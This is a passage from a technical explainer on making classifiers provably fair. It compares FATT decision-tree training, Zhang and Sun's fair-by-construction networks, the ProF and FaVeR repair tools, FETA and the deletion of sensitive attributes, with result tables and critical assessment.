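Ordinary training builds a decision tree one split at a time and chooses each split for how well it separates the labels. Fairness is hard to include in this procedure because it depends on the whole tree. FATT, the training method of Ranzato and colleagues, therefore compares complete trees. It gives each tree t the score

0.9 · accuracy(t) + 0.1 · fairness(t),

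with both terms measured on the training data and the fairness term computed by the verifier Silva. One percentage point of accuracy is worth as much as nine points of fairness.

FATT is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 32 trees and selects each parent with probability proportional to its score. Crossover then replaces a subtree of one parent with a subtree of another. Suppose one parent is the bank's three-leaf tree, which first tests whether the amount is at most 1.2. FATT might replace the branch for amounts up to 1.2 with a subtree that first tests whether the amount is at most 1.5. No input can reach the new subtree's branch for amounts above 1.5, so FATT prunes it. Finally, a mutation either turns a leaf into a new split or cuts a subtree back to a leaf.

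Ranzato and colleagues ran 10 rounds of this for German Credit and Communities and Crime, and 100 for the other datasets. Single trees did well enough that combining them into forests brought no significant benefit. The table compares these trees with random forests and ordinary single trees. Each cell gives accuracy, then fairness under the combined relation, both in percent, with the number of leaves in brackets.

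| Dataset | Random forest | Ordinary tree | Tree with size hints | FATT tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8 / 77.5 | 85.3 / 77.6 (270) | 84.8 / 87.5 (47) | 80.8 / 95.2 (43) |
| COMPAS | 66.6 / 30.9 | 65.9 / 22.3 (56) | 65.9 / 22.3 (56) | 64.1 / 86.0 (75) |
| Communities and Crime | 81.0 / 32.1 | 77.7 / 24.3 (48) | 77.4 / 60.7 (8) | 79.5 / 75.2 (11) |
| German Credit | 76.5 / 90.0 | 75.5 / 57.5 (115) | 73.5 / 86.0 (4) | 72.0 / 99.5 (2) |
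| Health | 85.3 / 2.9 | 83.9 / 80.0 (2,371) | 82.3 / 93.6 (100) | 77.9 / 97.0 (84) |
| Average | 78.4 / 46.7 | 77.7 / 52.3 (572) | 76.8 / 70.0 (43) | 74.9 / 90.6 (43) |

FATT almost doubles average fairness compared with the forests, but lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The comparison with ordinary trees is more informative, because on Health most of the improvement comes from using one tree instead of a forest. The ordinary tree is already fair for 80.0% of patients, compared with 2.9% for the forest.

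Average balanced accuracy falls more than accuracy does, from 72.9% for the forests to 66.3% for FATT. On Adult, it falls from 70.3% to 61.9%. Together with the accuracies, these figures imply that the FATT tree correctly classifies about a quarter of the people with high incomes, compared with about 46% for the forest.

The two-leaf German Credit tree described earlier has the highest fairness score but is the least useful to a bank. It catches only three or four of the 58 bad risks, whereas the forest catches about 19.

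The search also seems to miss better trees. Applying FATT's formula to the test results gives the ordinary trees a higher score on Adult (84.5 against 82.3) and on Health (83.5 against 79.8). FATT optimises the score on the training data, but the ranking is unlikely to reverse there, because large ordinary trees usually fit their training data even better than new data. The selection rule may be partly responsible, because it only weakly favours better trees. A tree that scores 0.80 becomes a parent only 1.14 times as often as one that scores 0.70.

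The search is random, and the FATT figures are medians of 1,000 runs. Accuracy varied little between runs, but fairness on COMPAS varied more, and the tree from the worst run was only about 10 percentage points fairer than the forest. It is therefore best to run FATT several times and choose a tree using validation data.

### Limiting the size of ordinary trees

A tree with many leaves has many thresholds, and each threshold is a place where similar people can get different labels. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained ordinary trees with limits on depth and on the minimum number of training rows per leaf, both taken from their best FATT trees. The table lists these as trees with size hints. On average, they are 17.7 points fairer than ordinary trees without these limits, and their accuracy is less than one point lower.

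On Adult and Health, these small trees are probably the better choice for most purposes. On Health, the FATT tree is 3.4 points fairer than the hinted tree but 4.4 points less accurate. On COMPAS, the hints changed nothing because the FATT tree was larger than the ordinary one, so its limits had no effect.

An analyst can also find good limits without FATT by training ordinary trees with many different limits and verifying each tree. Silva needs less than 0.1 milliseconds per person for trees of this size, so checking all 15,060 people in the Adult test set takes under two seconds.

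### Starting from a fair network

Zhang and Sun propose keeping neural networks fair throughout training. They start with tiny random weights and use Fairify, the solver-based verifier discussed earlier, to prove that the network is fair over the whole input space. This worked on all six of their datasets, but it was easy because the networks had not learned anything yet. Their accuracies on Adult, COMPAS and Health were 75.4%, 55.6% and 68.0%, exactly what a network would get by giving every input the same answer.

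Training then has to keep the network fair. To do this, Zhang and Sun use randomised response, a technique that hides a sensitive value by sometimes replacing it. Each time the network sees a training example, it gets the person's true sensitive value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1),

where k is the number of possible values, and a random other value the rest of the time. For two values and γ = 1, the true value appears 73% of the time.

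The proof uses two observations. First, if every neuron in the last hidden layer has the same value for a woman and an otherwise identical man, the output is also the same for both. Second, a small training step preserves this equality if each weight's gradient is the same for both sexes, or if the two gradients sum to zero. Zhang and Sun therefore choose γ before training so that the relevant gradients are zero on average.

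For a sex column coded as −1 and +1, this condition has a simple solution. The gradient of a first-layer neuron's weighted sum with respect to the weight on sex is the value shown to the network. For a person whose true value is s, its average is

p · s + (1 − p) · (−s) = (2p − 1)s,

which is zero only if p = ½ and so γ = 0. The network then sees a coin toss in place of each person's sex. It has no reason to use the column, much as if the column had been missing from the start.

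The guarantee is also weaker than "correct by construction" suggests. Under the theorem, the network is only "expected" to stay fair, and the proof uses a linear approximation accurate for small steps. The theorem also assumes equal neuron values, whereas Fairify proves equal labels. After training on random values, a small weight on sex can remain by chance and change the label of someone close to the decision boundary. Setting this weight to zero would remove the problem, but would be the same as deleting the column.

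Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks on nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Changing that attribute for each person in the test sets did not change any labels. Average accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell most on COMPAS, from 72.5% to 67.8%.

Zhang and Sun's comparison with Ruoss and colleagues is less reliable. For Law School, with sex as the sensitive attribute, they list fairness rates of 25.6% for ordinary training and 51.1% for the earlier method. Ruoss and colleagues published the same two numbers as certified rates for changes of both race and sex. If Zhang and Sun copied these numbers, their table compares rates proved for changes of both attributes with rates measured by testing changes of sex alone.

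On Adult, training took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while the method of Ruoss and colleagues took 497 seconds. The 122 seconds don't include the 38.1 minutes that Fairify needed to certify the starting network. Even with that time included, this approach is much faster than certifying an accurate network after training. Fairify spent 178 minutes on 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space for a network with 84.85% accuracy, finding counterexamples in 15 and leaving the other 6 undecided.

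### Repairing the last layer

Sometimes a network can't be retrained, for example because a bank bought it and never had the training data. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ProF, a tool that changes a trained network so that it is provably fair for a chosen list of people. The experiments used 100 people per network and up to 500 further training examples to preserve accuracy.

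ProF works in two stages. In the first, it computes a box for each listed person around the values that the last hidden layer can take for everyone similar to that person. It then adjusts all layers up to that point by gradient descent to shrink these boxes, so that similar people produce more similar inputs to the final layer. This stage alone provides no guarantee. In the second stage, ProF looks for the smallest change to the final layer's weights and constant that puts all scores in each set of similar people on one side of zero. A mixed-integer program chooses the side for each set.

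The paper's example network shows why precise bounds matter here too. Its score is

1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂).

The sensitive feature x₁ ranges from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary between −1 and 1. The input (4, 0) scores 0.2, but the similar input (8, 1) scores −0.6, so the network is unfair. Box bounds allow both neurons to reach 14 at once, so ProF would have to shrink both weights from −0.1 to −0.036 to keep the score from falling below zero. No actual input makes h₁ + h₂ larger than 16, so weights of −0.0625 would be enough. Symbolic linear bounds limit the sum to 19.6, which gives weights of −0.051 and changes the network less than boxes do.

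These tighter bounds make the problem harder for the solver because the score multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values. Ma and colleagues remove this product using linear programming duality. For fixed weights, finding the lowest score within the bounds is a linear program. Its dual assigns a multiplier to each bound, and every permitted choice of multipliers gives a lower limit on the score. The solver can therefore choose the new weights and the multipliers together, using only linear constraints.

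A solution proves fairness for everyone in the listed similar sets, and for nobody else. Ma and colleagues measured how far the improvement extended beyond them, in nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute:

| Share of inputs treated unfairly | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 people in the repair set | 9.22% | 0% |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% |

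Accuracy fell by 2.27 percentage points on average, and a repair took about 18 seconds. The results were similar when two sensitive attributes could change together, although on COMPAS with race and age, 3.7% of the dataset remained unfairly treated. Further tests used relations that allow a small numerical difference, such as one hour of work per week on Adult. In these tests, repair reduced the unfair share of the dataset from 6.68% to 0.52% on average.

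The program always has a solution, because setting the final weights to zero gives everybody the same label, so accuracy is essential for judging a repair. On German Credit, the repaired networks had no unfair cases in the dataset or among the random inputs, but their accuracy was 69.67%. Since 70% of the dataset's borrowers are good risks, the repaired networks may be giving almost everyone the same label.

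### Alternating repair and verification

A repair can also aim for fairness over the whole input space. *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, a 2025 conference paper by Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, describes FaVeR, a tool that alternates between searching for a counterexample and adjusting the network. In the search, a logic solver chooses which ReLUs are active, and a convex solver looks for a matching pair of inputs.

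When FaVeR finds an unfair pair, it compares each neuron's value on the two inputs and selects the neurons with the largest differences. It adjusts their incoming weights, starting at the last layer and moving backwards, and undoes any change that reduces accuracy too much. It then searches again, and if the solver proves that no unfair pair remains, this final search certifies the network. The paper's theorems about the adjustments show that the procedure ends, but not that the resulting network is fair.

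Fayyazi and colleagues tested 26 networks with up to 900 neurons. Three were already fair, and FaVeR repaired the other 23, taking 0.2 to 140 seconds for each. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Some of these repairs probably produced constant classifiers. All five German Credit networks started with accuracies between 69.33% and 71.37% and ended at 69.33%. A competing repair tool also produced networks with 69.33% accuracy. The update rule printed in the paper could cause this, because it lowers every incoming weight of a selected neuron, whether positive or negative. Hidden layers output only values of zero or more, so repeated updates push later neurons towards being permanently inactive.

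The paper doesn't explain why one certified Adult network, after repair, still gave different labels to 5.31% of randomly sampled "similar" pairs. The figure would have to be zero if these pairs met the certificate's definition of similarity. The test may have used a looser definition, but an auditor should confirm this before relying on the certificate.

### When deleting the sensitive attribute is enough

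A model without the sensitive columns always passes a pure category relation, so deleting them before training gives a proof for every possible person without any verification. On Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, repair with ProF left 1.48% of the dataset, or about 720 people, unfairly treated under this relation. A network without the race column would have left none. Neither Zhang and Sun nor Ma and colleagues include deletion among their baselines.

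Without retraining the network, the bank can also stop it from using an applicant's sex by entering the same value for everyone. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) instead runs the network on every possible combination of sensitive values and returns the most common label. People who differ only in those values get the same label, so the result is fair for any network.

Deleting the sensitive columns can reduce accuracy, however. Mohammadi and colleagues found their method more accurate than networks trained without these columns, with 75.3% against 70.3% on German Credit, 79.5% against 78.9% on Adult, and 84.1% against 74.2% on Law School. A vote, like these networks, depends only on the remaining columns, so the missing information alone probably doesn't explain the gap of about ten points on Law School. Training the networks better might close much of it.

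A stronger reason to keep the attribute during training is that doing so can stop the model from learning a proxy. In the bank's town, 80% of white applicants live in the north and 80% of black applicants in the south, and the two groups are the same size. Suppose past loan officers approved 80% of white and 50% of black applicants, regardless of district. Approval rates are then 74% in the north and 56% in the south, so a model trained without race learns to prefer the north. A model trained with race can learn that district made no difference, and averaging its predictions over both races gives 65% in each district. Both the first model and the averaged one satisfy the category relation, but only the first uses postcode as a proxy for race.

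Khedr and Shoukry also warn that deletion leaves such proxies in place. Training or repair under the same category relation doesn't remove them either, because it doesn't compare people with different postcodes.

Training achieves more than deletion when the relation also covers other differences. FATT's results show this. Its trees are fair under category changes for 100% of test cases on four datasets and 99.99% on Health, which deletion would have matched. But they also raise average fairness under noise from 58.5% to 90.6%, and deleting sex or race does nothing to stop a label from changing with a small difference in age or income. Benussi and colleagues, whose networks also lacked the sensitive columns, therefore trained them for fairness as well. Their method minimises

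λ · prediction loss + (1 − λ) · |f(x) − f(x*)|,

where x* is the person similar to x whose output differs most. By their certified bounds, this made networks fairer by orders of magnitude than a competing training method, but it took more computation.

Deleting the sex column is also not enough when the relation links sex to household role, because the network can still use the role. And a relation that corrects for disadvantage, as with the 100 extra SAT points in Binns's example, requires the model to have information about each applicant's group.

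An analyst can start with a model that omits the sensitive columns and certify it under the full relation. If the certified rate is too low, the counterexamples show which numerical features or linked columns cause the failures. Fair training or repair is worthwhile only if it improves on this model in both fairness and balanced accuracy, or gains enough in one to justify the loss in the other.
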